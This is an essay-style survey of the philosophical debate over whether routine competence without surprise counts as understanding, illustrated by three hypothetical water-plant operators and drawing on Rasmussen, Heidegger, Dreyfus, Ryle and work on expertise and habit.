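# Whether routine competence without surprise amounts to understanding

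## What do routine competence, surprise and understanding mean here?

Philosophers, psychologists and engineers disagree about whether doing a job reliably amounts to understanding it. The disagreement is hardest to settle when nothing has ever gone wrong, because people with very different states of mind can succeed in familiar conditions. It arises in epistemology (the theory of knowledge), research on expertise, the study of industrial accidents and, more recently, arguments about AI systems.

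### Three operators at a water plant

Suppose three operators, Ames, Boyd and Carr, work separate shifts at a water plant. When the pressure in a storage tank rises above its limit, a switch on the tank turns on a warning light in the control room, and the operator on duty opens a relief valve. The pressure falls and the light goes out. Each operator has answered 1,000 of these alarms, all correctly, and the pressure really was over the limit each time.

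Ames acts on the light. If the switch jammed one night and the light stayed dark while the pressure climbed, Ames would notice nothing, because the light is dark on any quiet night. Boyd also acts on the light, but she would notice that something was wrong, perhaps from the groaning of the pipes, and would have no idea what to do. Carr knows that the light indicates tank pressure, so on hearing the same groan she would read the pressure gauge.

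One might say that all three understand the situation, since each has done what it called for 1,000 times in a row, or that only Carr does. Boyd is harder to classify because she can tell when things are not as usual, which Ames can't, but this would be of no practical help to her on the night it mattered. A supervisor who had only the alarm log could not tell the three apart.

The case is invented, but it is close to a distinction from the study of real control rooms. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Rasmussen, who worked at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, argued that an operator can read the same instrument in three ways. His example is a flowmeter. An operator can treat the reading as a signal and make continuous small corrections to hold it at a set point. The operator can also treat it as a sign that triggers a stored response, such as recalibrating the meter when it reads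 above zero with the valve closed. Or the operator can treat it as a symbol to reason with. If the reading is still above zero after recalibration, the operator considers what in the pipes could cause it and thinks of a leak.

The light is a sign for Ames and a symbol for Carr. Boyd doesn't fit neatly into the scheme, though Rasmussen's own evidence includes people in a position somewhat like hers. He quotes testimony that operators gave to Congress after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. One operator described the crew trying to work out which of several procedures to follow, when nobody had written a procedure for what was happening.

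### Competence and understanding

Competence is the ability to succeed reliably at a task, and an agent's behaviour determines whether it has that ability. Competence is routine if the agent has shown it only under the conditions in which it practised, and robust if it persists when those conditions change. All three operators have routine competence at answering alarms, but the log doesn't show whether any of them has robust competence.

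Any definition of understanding risks deciding in advance whether routine competence without surprise amounts to it. As a working description, understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a situation or subject depend on one another. This follows a common view in recent epistemology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), many philosophers think we grasp dependence relations, including causal ones. Some of them picture this grasp as a map with arrows from causes to effects, and a person who has taken in the map can work out what would follow if one item on it changed.

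Carr's map would have only two arrows, one from the tank pressure through the switch to the light and one from the tank pressure to the gauge. No arrow runs from the light back to the tank, so unscrewing the bulb would not affect the water. Reading the gauge makes sense because a jammed switch breaks the path to the light but leaves the path to the gauge intact.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers disagree about whether the ability to use such a map goes beyond ordinary knowledge. Catherine Elgin, Henk de Regt and Daniel Wilkenfeld hold that people who grasp connections can do things that others cannot, as when a mechanic makes sense of an engine she has never seen before. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa reply that the abilities involved are nothing special, since even knowing that a traffic light is red requires the ability to track its colour as it changes.

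The working description treats understanding as something in the mind and competence as something shown in behaviour. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) draw the same distinction in *Why We Care About Understanding*, and add that even robust competence need not rest on understanding. Achilles, for example, may win fights under many conditions largely because he is strong and quick. For Queloz and Beckmann, understanding means having a mental model, an internal representation that preserves the relations among the parts of what it represents. This model can be tacit, so on their account Carr would not need to be able to put hers into words.

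Understanding probably also comes in degrees. *Explicating objectual understanding*, a paper on the understanding of whole subjects, ties it partly to how well a person can use a theory and how well the theory fits the facts, both of which can vary. So the answer to "which of them understands?" may be something like "Carr more than Boyd", with no sharp line between understanding and not understanding.

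The word also covers several different objects, and an example about one can mislead when the argument is about another.

*Meaning and understanding* (Rumfitt, 1998) describes a traditional view on which understanding a sentence means correctly recovering its meaning. Ames could do that with the line in the plant manual that reads "the light indicates tank pressure" and still never use that information. Philosophers call understanding of a topic or subject matter "objectual". *An Anatomy of Understanding* (Elgin, 2023) contrasts it with "propositional" understanding, which a person can express in a single sentence, such as understanding why the valve opened last night. Propositional understanding is therefore different from understanding the sentence that expresses it. Elgin also argues that objectual understanding can't consist only of true beliefs, because science gives us understanding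 through models and idealizations that are not strictly true.

Understanding a situation is narrower than understanding a subject and more tied to the moment. A professor of hydraulics understands the subject but might be helpless in this control room, not knowing which light belongs to which tank. Carr might fail an exam in hydraulics. The question is whether the operators understand their situation with this tank and this light tonight.

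### Expectation and surprise

An expectation is a state, conscious or not, that an event can fulfil or violate. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, describe two ways an expectation can arise. A cue that has regularly preceded an event can arouse it directly, or the agent can infer that the event is coming. An expectation can also be a probability distribution over possible events.

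Surprise is an agent's registering that an expectation has been violated. That asks for more than a mismatch between expectation and fact. As Barto and colleagues put it, surprise needs a mechanism that compares the two. It asks for less than a feeling, however. The 2020 review *Novelty Manipulations, Memory Performance, and Predictive Coding* describes the surprise response as an interruption of ongoing thought and a shift of attention to the source of the discrepancy, followed by learning; conscious experience may accompany it or may not. (A further term, surprisal, is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened, and it can be high although the agent notices nothing.)

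These definitions make Ames's case less simple than it first looked. He surely has expectations about the light: when he opens the valve he expects it to go out, and he would be surprised if it stayed on. But he lacks a working expectation about the tank. He may have no expectation at all for a groan from the pipes to violate, or he may have a dormant one that he never compares with what he hears. Either way, he can be surprised in general but not about the tank, which is what matters here. Asking whether an agent can be surprised therefore requires specifying by what.

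Surprise also differs from novelty, which is a difference between the present case and the practised ones. Barto and colleagues complain that researchers use the two words almost interchangeably. In their example, you find your car locked when you thought you had just unlocked it, which is surprising even though a locked car is familiar. *Novelty is not surprise*, a 2021 study of human decision-making, measures surprise by how unexpected the next state is, given a learned model of the world, the current state and the action just taken. It measures novelty by how rarely that state has occurred, regardless of what anyone expected.

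Whether novelty can come without surprise is less clear. Barto and colleagues think that surprise often, and perhaps always, accompanies novelty, because an agent that is always making predictions will not have predicted the new thing. But their argument works only if the agent detects the novelty. With the switch jammed, Ames is in a situation he has never been in before, but it looks to him like an ordinary evening.

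### Three readings of "without surprise"

To say that someone has worked for years without surprise can mean three things, and they have little to do with one another.

"Without surprise" can mean that nothing unexpected has happened. This is a fact about the plant's history, and it is equally true of Ames, Boyd and Carr. It can result from luck or from people's arrangements. In *Two Courses of Expertise*, Hatano and Inagaki (1984) imagine an amateur gardener who raises flowers by following instructions in a greenhouse that controls its own temperature and humidity. The gardener succeeds repeatedly without knowing what conditions the flowers need or what the fertilizer contains. The greenhouse has removed the variation that might have surprised her.

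"Without surprise" can mean that the agent cannot register the unexpected. This is a fact about the agent, so Ames would still go years without being surprised by the tank even at a plant where switches jammed every week.

A lack of surprise can also mean that the agent's model is so good that little is unexpected. An operator who knows that the switch tends to stick after a hard frost will not be much surprised when it does. Queloz and Beckmann have this sense in mind when they write that a good mental model makes its domain less surprising to the person who has it. This sense, the only one of the three that sounds like praise, describes how well the agent's expectations fit the world.

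The readings can also overlap. Ames, for example, has had an uneventful career and is blind to one kind of event. An argument goes wrong when it starts from one reading and ends on another. "Nothing has surprised him in twenty years, so he must know that plant inside out" infers from an uneventful history that he has an excellent model of the plant. The premise would be just as true of a man who had failed to notice twenty years of near misses.

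### Five kinds of novelty

If we can't tell the operators apart under quiet conditions, we can change the conditions. An operator who copes with one kind of change may fail at another, so it helps to distinguish at least five kinds.

1. A new instance of a familiar type. Alarm number 1,001 comes on a colder night than any before, with a slightly different volume of water in the tank. Strictly speaking every alarm was new in this sense, and Ames has dealt with 1,000 of them.
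2. Familiar parts newly combined. The high-pressure light and the low-flow light come on together. The operators have seen each many times, but never both at once. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, whose work Barto and colleagues draw on, called this relative novelty, as against the absolute novelty of a stimulus with features one has never met.
3. A familiar cue that stops being reliable. The switch jams and the light no longer follows the pressure. Nothing need look new at all, which is what makes this kind dangerous. At Three Mile Island a panel light showed that the power that opened a relief valve had gone off, and the operators took the valve to be shut. It had stuck open, and it stayed open for more than two hours.
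4. A changed goal. During a large fire in the town, the manager wants the tank held above its usual limit for an hour to keep the hydrants supplied. The equipment works as it always has, and the practised response to the light is now the wrong one.
5. A new type of problem. A solvent leaks into the plant's intake. No light on the panel has anything to do with it, and opening or closing the relief valve is beside the point.

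The boundaries are not sharp, especially around the last kind. Berlyne thought that any new experience must resemble earlier ones to some degree, at least for an adult, so how new a "new type" is depends on how finely one sorts the earlier experiences.

In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) sort plant events into those familiar to operators, those unfamiliar to operators but anticipated by the designers, and those that nobody anticipated. Their categories depend on who was prepared for the event, while the five kinds depend on what has changed, so the same event can be classified both ways. At any plant, a jammed switch is a cue that has become unreliable, but Boyd is stuck unless the designers foresaw it and wrote a procedure for her to follow.

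Carr's advantage is also specific. Knowing what the light indicates helps her with a jammed switch and probably with the fire, but nothing in the story suggests that it would help her with the solvent. To pass René Descartes's test for a mind, a creature must be able to act suitably in all the circumstances of life. That would take something like all five kinds at once, which Carr hasn't shown.

### Being understanding and being evidence of it

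Two claims about the 1,000 alarms are easy to confuse. The first is that answering them correctly *is* understanding the situation, with no further fact to discover. The second is that doing so is *evidence* of understanding, a separate state that usually underlies such success but might be missing.

Some philosophers hold a version of the first view, though they usually mean a richer competence than the one recorded in the operators' log. Queloz and Beckmann cite Robert Brandom, who holds that a student of mathematics should practise the moves until he masters them rather than wait for an inner light to go on, and that this mastery is the understanding. If bare routine competence were enough, Ames, Boyd and Carr would understand their situation equally well, and we would need another name for whatever separates them. Queloz and Beckmann take the second view. They argue that two people can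 have the same track record but differently organised minds, and that we ask about understanding because track records are limited and tend to come from routine conditions.

On the evidential view, the strength of the evidence depends on which hypotheses are compared, because evidence favours one over another to the extent that it is more likely under the first. An operator choosing at random between two valves would produce a perfect log with a probability of one in 2 to the power of 1,000, so the log is strong evidence against guessing. But an operator like Ames would produce it about as surely as one like Carr, so it gives almost no reason to prefer either description, and another 1,000 alarms of the same sort would add nothing.

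Suppose the light had been wrong on five of the occasions, that Carr would have coped every time, and that someone like Ames would have got through each by luck half the time. His chance of a perfect log falls to one in 32. We would learn more about how the two differ from those five alarms than from the other 995. Rasmussen similarly argues that only tests of a model's limits and errors, not successful performance, can validate a theory of human performance. He was writing about the psychologist's model of the operator, but the same reasoning applies to the operator's model of the plant.

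Hatano and Inagaki speculate that people whose materials and conditions keep varying have to adjust their methods, and so tend to learn why the methods work. A traditional farmer is more likely to learn this way than the greenhouse gardener. If they are right, a long record in a changeable setting is also indirect evidence of understanding, because working in such a setting tends to produce it.

The same ambiguity affects the proposed alternatives to routine success. Hatano and Inagaki say we credit someone with understanding a skill when she can explain why it works, or can at least judge which variations on it would be appropriate or adapt it when the constraints change. Each of these could be part of understanding, or merely a better symptom of it than an unbroken log. Suppose Carr retires after her thousandth alarm and the switch has never jammed. If coping with a bad light is only a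 symptom, she understood her situation all along and never had occasion to show it. If it is part of understanding, then understanding her situation required an ability she never used, and the log doesn't show whether she had it.

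## Is practised skill already a form of understanding?

People often credit someone with understanding because she is good at something. They say that a carpenter understands wood, or that a nurse understands how to calm a frightened patient, without first asking for a theory. In *Being-in as Such*, a chapter of *Being and Time* (1927), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger notes that understanding a thing can mean being able to manage it or being a match for it. If that is what understanding is, the operators' 1,000 correct answers are understanding and not just evidence of it.

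### The hammer

According to Thornton (2010), in *Clinical judgement, expertise and skilled coping*, philosophers traditionally assumed that we most basically grasp objects as stuff that takes up space. Heidegger starts instead from someone who opens a door by using the latch, without first perceiving a piece of metal and then attaching a purpose to it. He calls things we meet in this way "equipment", and he thinks that no item of equipment exists by itself. A pen is a pen because there is ink, paper and a table to write on, and each of these is there to do something that serves a further purpose.

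Heidegger's best-known example is the hammer. In his view, someone who only stares at a hammer can describe how it looks but still miss what it is. The less she stares at it and the more she uses it, the better she grasps it as a hammer. While she works, her attention is on what she is making and no longer on the tool. Heidegger calls a tool in smooth use "ready-to-hand".

Heidegger holds that the skilled use of tools has its own kind of sight, which he calls circumspection. A carpenter keeps track of how the board, the nails and the half-finished job relate to one another without explicitly thinking about any of them. This comes close to the working description of understanding as a grasp of dependence, because the carpenter grasps that one thing is for the sake of the next and only lacks a statement of it.

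So Ames may have more than a reflex. He treats the light as a signal to go to the valve and the valve as a way to put out the light, and he goes from one to the other without looking anything up. Carr can turn the same valve at the same moment, but does it to lower the pressure in the tank, and takes the light going out as a sign that it has worked.

Heidegger separates the everyday sense of "understanding", being able to manage something, from his own technical sense. In the technical sense, a person is competent at existing, which for Heidegger means living toward possibilities that matter to her, rather than at hammering or any other task. He thinks everyone understands herself in this way for as long as she exists, so this sense can't distinguish Ames from Carr, or either of them from a trainee on her first morning. Heidegger claims that the intellectual kind of understanding, the kind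 we contrast with explaining, derives from this basic kind. But he doesn't claim that anyone who is good at a job thereby understands it, so a defender of practised skill who cites the hammer passage has to argue for that herself.

### Does breakdown create understanding or reveal it?

Heidegger describes three ways in which smooth activity can come to a halt.

A user discovers that a tool is damaged by trying to use it, not by inspecting it and listing its properties, and the tool then becomes conspicuous. When a tool is missing, she can't help noticing the things still on the bench, and the more urgently she needs the missing one, the more they seem merely to lie there. Something that is neither damaged nor missing can also be in the way, so that she has to deal with it before she can do anything else.

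An interruption of this kind, such as a hammer breaking, makes the carpenter notice what she needed the tool for, and with it the whole workshop. Heidegger's wording mostly suggests that she already understood the workshop, since the context lights up "not as something never seen before" but as a whole that she had in sight all along. On that reading, the breakdown shows her an understanding she would have had even if the hammer had never broken. If the breakdown instead gave her that understanding, a person whose tools never failed would understand less.

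Heidegger's next paragraph is harder to reconcile with this. He writes that when a tool is missing, we see "for the first time" what it was for and what it went with, which sounds like learning something. The two passages are consistent if only the noticing is new. Heidegger uses "disclosed" for what is open to us whether or not we have noticed it. For example, a typist may have hit the B key for years but notice where it is only when it sticks.

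But a breakdown can reveal only the understanding an operator already has. If the relief valve seized up, all three operators would discover it in the same way, by turning the handle to no effect. Carr would then consider the tank, the pressure and the gauge, while Ames might see little more than a light that he can't put out.

The jammed switch is a stranger case, because for Ames it isn't a breakdown at all. Breakdown happens to someone whose activity runs up against something, and on a night when the light stays dark Ames has no activity to interrupt. Heidegger's three forms don't cover equipment that fails silently. (The American philosopher John Haugeland later made an openness to being brought up short a condition of understanding.)

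In his 1991 commentary on Heidegger's *Being and Time*, Hubert Dreyfus accepted the most extreme consequence of the idea that breakdown only reveals understanding that is already there. He imagined an earthly paradise whose people have skills that fit their world so well that they never need to deliberate or plan. Since he held that everyday skill is the basis of all intelligibility, he had no reason to deny that these people understand their world. But the paradise seems to resemble Hatano and Inagaki's greenhouse, in that something keeps conditions regular, and we would want to know how the inhabitants would manage if it stopped.

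### Why explicit knowledge might rest on coping

Dreyfus calls fluent practical activity without deliberation "skilled coping". His examples include holding a conversation, driving and chopping onions. According to White, in *Hubert Dreyfus*, he treats these activities as the model of human intelligence rather than a lower level of it. White compares the usual approach, which starts from deliberation, to studying engines by looking under the hood of a broken-down car.

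Thornton finds two arguments in Dreyfus for the claim that explicit knowledge depends on coping. One concerns how thought can be about the world at all. A child can believe that Father Christmas will call, although no such person exists, but a pianist can't play a piano that isn't there. Because coping needs a real object, it looks like the better place to start. This argument shows a difference between believing and doing, but it doesn't show that believing depends on doing.

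The other argument, a regress, is stronger. Suppose picking out a red square from a tray of coloured shapes were a matter of following rules. One rule might be to count the sides and call the shape a square if there are four. To apply it, a person has to identify a side, so she needs another rule, perhaps to check that some points fall on the shortest line between the ends. Then she needs a rule for finding points. If applying a rule always required a further rule, she could never begin. If someone replies that she follows the lowest rules automatically, without instructions, Dreyfus answers that we could just as well say skilled behaviour needs no unconscious instructions at any level. At some point people simply respond correctly to the case in front of them, and every explicit rule relies on this.

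The argument seems sound, but it shows only that explicit knowledge depends on something other than more explicit knowledge, not that this something is understanding. A thermostat responds to its circumstances without consulting a rule, and Ames reaching for the valve may be more like the thermostat than like the pianist.

Dreyfus can reply that a person who copes responds to what things mean in light of her purposes. In White's example, someone about to cut onions sees a chef's knife on the kitchen counter as something to chop with, while someone clearing up sees it as something to put away. Neither has to stop and think. Similarly, on the night of the fire at the water plant, the manager wants the tank above its usual limit. A coper in Dreyfus's sense who took in this new purpose would no longer see the light as a signal to open the valve. We can't tell from Ames's ordinary alarms whether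 he would adjust in this way.

Some scholars doubt that Dreyfus got any of this from Heidegger, and White reports that "Dreidegger" is now a name for the philosopher who appears in Dreyfus's books. Jeuk (2022), in *The pragmatist domestication of Heidegger*, argues that Dreyfus imposed on *Being and Time* a division from analytic philosophy, with know-how and skilled action on one side and knowledge-that and theory on the other. On Jeuk's reading, Heidegger recognises a single form of understanding that is neither of these nor a mixture of them, and that underlies theorizing as much as hammering. Heidegger's text gives this reading some support. He denies that the theorist merely observes while the practical person merely acts, because observing is itself a way of being concerned with things and acting has its own sight.

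If Jeuk is right, Dreyfus can no longer cite Heidegger for support, but he keeps the regress argument, which came out of his criticism of early AI research and doesn't depend on Heidegger. The answer to our question could still be yes, since on Jeuk's reading Heidegger thinks that things are most intelligible to us when we deal with them in the ordinary way. But the comparison between the operators would change. When Carr reasons about the gauge, she would be using the same kind of understanding as when she turns the valve, rather than adding a superior kind.

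### From novice to expert

Dreyfus's position needs an account of how coping improves, because understanding comes in degrees. He developed one with his brother Stuart. In *Intelligence without representation*, Dreyfus (2002) follows an adult learner through five stages, using driving and chess as examples.

The novice driver relies on features that anyone can recognise without experience. Her instructor tells her to shift into second when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. As an advanced beginner, she also listens for whether the engine is racing or straining. No description captures these sounds, so she has to learn them from examples. Before long she recognises more things that might matter than she can handle, and driving becomes exhausting.

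The learner driver reaches the third stage, which Dreyfus labels "competence", by adopting a plan that determines what she can ignore. Coming off the freeway, she considers her speed, the road surface and how rushed she is, and decides she is going too fast. Then she has to choose between easing off the accelerator, releasing it completely and braking. Because she made the choice herself, she is relieved if it works and shaken if the car begins to skid. Dreyfus thinks learners need this emotional involvement to progress further, and that those who resist the risk stagnate.

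A proficient driver on a wet bend senses at once that she is going too fast, but she still has to work out what to do about it. An expert makes the right adjustment with her foot without working it out first.

Dreyfus attributes expertise to finer discrimination between situations rather than to actions becoming automatic. The expert has met many situations that look alike to a less experienced person but call for different responses, and she has learned to tell them apart. Dreyfus cites an estimate that a chess master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position. Excellent players can also move every five to ten seconds without playing much worse, which leaves them little time for analysis. On his account, they respond quickly because they have learned to sort positions so finely.

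This kind of coping need not be routine. White describes how a basketball player adjusts her dribbling to asphalt or hardwood, to a slope in the ground, and to the effect of cold on the ball and her fingers. Thornton draws on field studies by Andrew Smith, Catherine Pope and colleagues, who watched anaesthetists balance case notes, monitor readings that can mislead, and the patient's appearance. In one case, a student proposed following the standard guideline, but an experienced anaesthetist set it aside because of something about that patient.

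The same studies show how local such expertise can be. A consultant of fifteen years' standing told the researchers that he had felt "like a fish out of water" after a change in his working environment, and that an expert in one operating theatre may not be an expert in the theatre next door. By contrast, the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, on whom Dreyfus also drew, describes a skilled organist who quickly adjusts to an instrument with more or fewer keyboards than her own. Both the consultant and the organist respond finely to particulars, but the organist's skill transfers more easily to a new setting, and the five stages don't explain why.

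Even dull routines may contain more adjustment than they appear to. Philip Agre, an AI researcher at MIT in the 1980s, studied everyday activities such as making breakfast. He and his colleague David Chapman argued that people decide what to do from moment to moment, based on the current situation, rather than following a stored plan. On this account, a routine is the pattern that emerges when someone continually improvises in a world that stays much the same. If Agre is right, a monotonous log shows that the alarms were repetitive, but the operators may still have been adjusting their responses to each one. Even if they were, it doesn't follow that any of them would have improvised well when something went seriously wrong.

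Ames makes trouble for Dreyfus's stages. Judged by his fluency he is an expert, since he never deliberates. Judged by what he responds to he has never left the first stage, because "when the light comes on, open the valve" is just the kind of rule that an instructor gives a novice. Dreyfus expected fluency and discrimination to grow together, and his description of learning explains why. When a situation doesn't clearly call for one response, or the response turns out badly, the learner refines her sense of what kind of situation it was. A thousand alarms that all ended well gave Ames nothing to refine. By Dreyfus's own lights, then, an uneventful career is poor training. (Gilbert Ryle would have called what Ames has a habit, and Ellen Fridland objects that Dreyfus can't account for the control that skill involves.)

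### Mastery in reasoning

The case for practised skill can rest on skill in reasoning as well as skill with hammers and cars. In 2009, Robert Brandom identified understanding mathematics with mastering it, and by mastery he meant "practical inferential abilities", or abilities to make moves in reasoning. A student who understands fractions can tell what follows from a claim about them and what would rule it out, even for sums she has never seen.

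Philipp Koralus (2022) makes a slightly different proposal, which Queloz and Beckmann quote alongside Brandom's and also reject. He says that competence is what is worth caring about in the notion of understanding, and recommends that we concentrate on it from now on, in both human reasoning and AI. Koralus could be right even if Brandom were wrong about what understanding is, because Koralus's claim is about which question deserves our attention. If two operators would do equally well on every possible night, then on Koralus's view it would hardly matter whether only one of them "really" understood.

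### Concepts and reflection in absorbed action

Brandom's student makes inferences, which require concepts, but Dreyfus thought that skilled coping involved no concepts. Dan Zahavi collects Dreyfus's boldest statements in *Mindedness mindlessness and first person authority*. Dreyfus held that the contents of our bodily skills are non-conceptual, non-linguistic, non-rational and not even mental. He also held that mindedness is the enemy of coping, and that a person who is totally absorbed in what she is doing ceases to be a subject.

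One of Dreyfus's examples was Chuck Knoblauch, a second baseman for the New York Yankees who could still make difficult plays when he had no time to think, but began to throw wildly on easy ones, when he did have time. John McDowell, a philosopher at Pittsburgh who holds that concepts pervade human experience and action, disagreed with Dreyfus about the case. He took it to show what happens when thought becomes detached from the activity, not that thought was absent while the throws were good. As Thornton explains McDowell's view, a person can exercise a concept in a particular act even if nobody could spell out its content apart from such acts. An anaesthetist who knows exactly how to position a patient's head may have no better way to express that knowledge than to do it.

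Thornton sides with McDowell on this point but keeps Dreyfus's claim that judgement about particular situations comes first. He argues that if coping were free of concepts, a doctor's expertise would split into a mindless knack and a body of medical knowledge, and it would be a mystery how either could inform the other. Dreyfus addresses the connection in the passages that White quotes, where he holds that people can step back from unthinking engagement and transform it, and so meet new structures that they can think about. But he insists that these structures weren't implicit in the coping beforehand, which leaves Thornton's mystery largely unsolved.

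The two sides may disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. *McDowell and Dreyfus on unreflective action* (2010) finds that they agree on the importance of bodily skill and of discernment in particular situations. White reports Joseph Rouse's diagnosis, which distinguishes two possible meanings of "conceptual". The word might describe something that actually happens in a person as she acts, and Dreyfus has grounds for doubting that this is always present. Or it might mean that we can properly hold what she does to rational standards, which none of his arguments address.

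Skill can count as understanding on either view, but that is easier to accept on McDowell's. If concepts are involved when Carr goes to the gauge, her reason for going is already part of what she does, and she isn't making it up when she gives it afterwards. Dreyfus has to defend a form of understanding that belongs to no particular mind, at least while the absorption lasts.

His claim that experts at their best don't reflect is also a claim about experience, so researchers can ask experts about it. The Danish philosopher Simon Høffding has observed and interviewed the four members of the Danish String Quartet for more than ten years, according to a University of Oslo article. In *Playing together without communicating?*, Schiavio and Høffding describe 12 hours of interviews recorded while the quartet toured Denmark and England in 2012 and 2013. The questions were mainly about perception,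 intention, absorption and the players' sense of themselves and one another.

In *What is skilled coping?* (2014), Høffding reports that the players described a range of connected states, from highly reflective ones to trance-like absorption, all of them part of expert playing. He concludes that Dreyfus's opposition between coping and reflection is too simple. In *From ragdoll to battle commander* (2018), Høffding describes the focus and awareness of each of the four players, and distinguishes their general way of performing from more unusual experiences of "intense" absorption. If intense absorption is unusual, Dreyfus treated a special case as the norm.

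Four musicians are a small sample, and their interviews about a concert can't settle what was guiding their playing at the time. Dreyfus could also say that coping produced the performance and their reflections only accompanied it. Still, he relied a good deal on how expertise feels from the inside, and these experts report something more varied. Barbara Montero makes a related point, which Bergamin (2017) summarises. She argues that true experts don't act on autopilot, because their skill depends on constant monitoring and a desire to improve.

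If Carr pauses when she hears the groan and reasons her way to the gauge, then on a strict reading of the five stages she hasn't yet reached expertise. But if reflection can be part of expert performance, the pause doesn't count against her.

### What everyday understanding conceals

Heidegger counts everyday know-how as understanding, but he thinks it conceals a great deal. The second half of *Being-in as Such* is about idle talk, curiosity and ambiguity. In idle talk, people pass on what others say about a thing without ever having worked it out for themselves. They manage well enough because everyone around them talks and acts in the same way. A person can be thoroughly familiar with something in this way and still have most of it hidden from her.

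Dreyfus has an answer, though White notes that it arguably stretches the text. Someone living what Heidegger calls authentically experiences the practical world in fine detail and can respond to the particular situation. An inauthentic person experiences the same situation as a set of general features and does what one generally does. On that reading, Heidegger is criticising skill that is limited to the typical case, not skill as such. Skill is then still linked to understanding, but practised success alone is not enough for it.

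All three operators understand the alarm in the everyday sense of being able to manage it, but they differ in whether they understand the situation with the tank. Ames responds to one general feature and not to the particular night, so Dreyfus can't credit him with understanding the situation, however fluent he is. Boyd can hear that tonight is different, which Ames can't, but she has no response to the difference, and Dreyfus's expert needs both. Dreyfus can credit Carr with understanding because she goes to the gauge, whether or not she could draw the map that explains why.

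## What separates intelligent skill from habit?

Ames doesn't fit any of Dreyfus's stages, because he is as fluent as an expert but relies on a single rule, as a novice would. If he lacks something Carr has, it doesn't show in how smoothly he gets to the valve. In *The Concept of Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) proposed a way to tell such people apart. He thought that practice can produce either a skill, which is a form of intelligence, or a mere habit, which isn't, and that an observer may see no difference between them on a given occasion.

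### Drill and training

Ryle compares two kinds of walking. After early childhood, we walk along pavements without minding our steps. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, in a high wind, thinks about what he is doing. He tests his footing, saves his strength and is ready for an emergency. He tends not to repeat mistakes, and when a new trick works he keeps it and tries to improve on it, so he is teaching himself to walk on such ground while he crosses it.

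Ryle concludes that each performance of a mere habit is a replica of the ones before it, whereas in an intelligent practice the earlier performances modify the later ones. He also thinks that we acquire habits by drill and intelligent skills by training. In drill, a recruit repeats the same rifle movements until he can do them in his sleep. Training is for skills such as map reading, which a soldier isn't expected to do without thinking. It includes plenty of drill, but the teacher also criticises and gives examples so that the pupil develops his own judgement.

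Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, quote a later passage in which Ryle applies this to arithmetic. A child who can only recite the multiplication tables from beginning to end has barely begun to learn them. He must be able to answer questions out of order, and to say how many toes are in a room with six people.

Ryle locates the mountaineer's intelligence in how he takes his steps, rather than in thinking that goes on before or behind them. He calls the opposing view the "intellectualist legend" and answers it with the kind of regress that Dreyfus used, since choosing a suitable rule to follow would itself take intelligence. A clown who trips on purpose is doing one thing cleverly, not thinking and then tripping. A boy who picks up chess by watching others knows how to play if he makes the permitted moves and protests when his opponent breaks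 the rules, even if he can't state them.

Ryle does not call a circus seal intelligent for performing its tricks flawlessly, or a clock for keeping good time, because they meet a standard without applying it. To apply a standard, an agent has to be ready to notice and correct lapses.

### What a faultless performance leaves open

Ryle compares readiness to the brittleness of glass. A pane can be brittle without ever breaking, because calling it brittle means that it would shatter if struck. Readiness is likewise a disposition rather than an event that a camera could record. Ryle calls habits and reflexes "single-track" dispositions because they show themselves in nearly the same way each time, whereas a skill can show itself in indefinitely many ways.

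This is why a single success doesn't show which of the two produced it. A soldier who hits the bull's-eye may have been lucky. If it was skill, he can get on or near the bull's-eye again when the wind strengthens or the target moves. To find out, we would check his next shots and his past record, and listen to how he explains a miss or advises the man beside him. Ryle thinks that a modest number of different signs is usually enough to decide the question, though no single sign is.

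The operators' log rules out luck, but Ryle had in mind a more varied collection of performances. A soldier could hit 1,000 bull's-eyes at one range in still air and leave us unsure whether he would know to allow for wind. The supervisor could get more varied evidence without waiting for a switch to jam. She could ask each operator to train a newcomer and listen to what the operator says when the newcomer gets something wrong.

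The comparison with glass also applies to Carr, who could have the ability to cope with a jammed switch even if she never uses it in her quiet career.

It does expose a tension in Ryle's account, though. Carr's thousandth turn of the valve may copy her first as closely as Ames's does, because nothing has given her a reason to change it. Both are therefore acting from habit if the test is whether earlier performances have modified later ones, but they differ if the test is what they are ready to do. Readiness seems the better test, since Ryle relies on it in the case of the bull's-eye, and someone can meet it even if their job has been easy.

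Bäckström and Gustafsson draw attention to Ryle's claim that executing something and understanding it are different exercises of the same knowledge. Someone who knows how to tie a clove-hitch uses that knowledge when she ties one, when she teaches the knot, and when she works out which mistake produced a botched one. On this view, a skilled person, unlike someone with only a habit, already understands performances of that kind. It is less clear that the skilled person must also understand why the knot holds.

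### Are habits really so rigid?

Ryle's contrast depends on habits being as uniform as he says, which many philosophers now deny. Hutto and Robertson, in *Clarifying the Character of Habits* (2020), argue that what we do from habit is flexible and adjustable and has an intelligence of its own. Miyahara, Ransom and Gallagher, in *What the situation affords* (2020), find a similar view in Merleau-Ponty and the American pragmatist John Dewey, for whom habit is a general bodily responsiveness to the world and can involve a thoughtful attitude.

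Nathan Brett used Ryle's own example to argue against him, as Tsai (2022) reports in *Habit*. Brett pointed out that even a dry pavement has kerbs and other pedestrians. We often avoid them without deciding to pay attention, so the adapting must be part of the habit. Good walking habits are also part of what makes a good mountaineer, and Brett saw no sharp line between walking on a pavement and mountaineering on ice.

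Huffermann (2024), in *Correcting Ryle's Mistake*, goes further and argues that no action is ever a replica of an earlier one. His evidence comes from the Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein, who recorded the movements of professional blacksmiths as they cut metal with a hammer and chisel. The hammer's path varied little from blow to blow, but the smiths' joint angles varied a great deal. Even with practice, the smiths solved the same problem slightly differently each time instead of repeating one best sequence of movements. Bernstein called this "repetition without repetition".

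The blacksmiths show that variation in joints and muscles can't make skill special, because it is present in everything we do. But Ryle doesn't need habits to be identical at that level. Ames's arm surely takes a slightly different path to the valve each night, but he always opens the valve when the light comes on, whatever the water is doing. This is the sort of sameness that worried Ryle. Brett's kerbs are a better counterexample, since the walker responds to what is in front of him.

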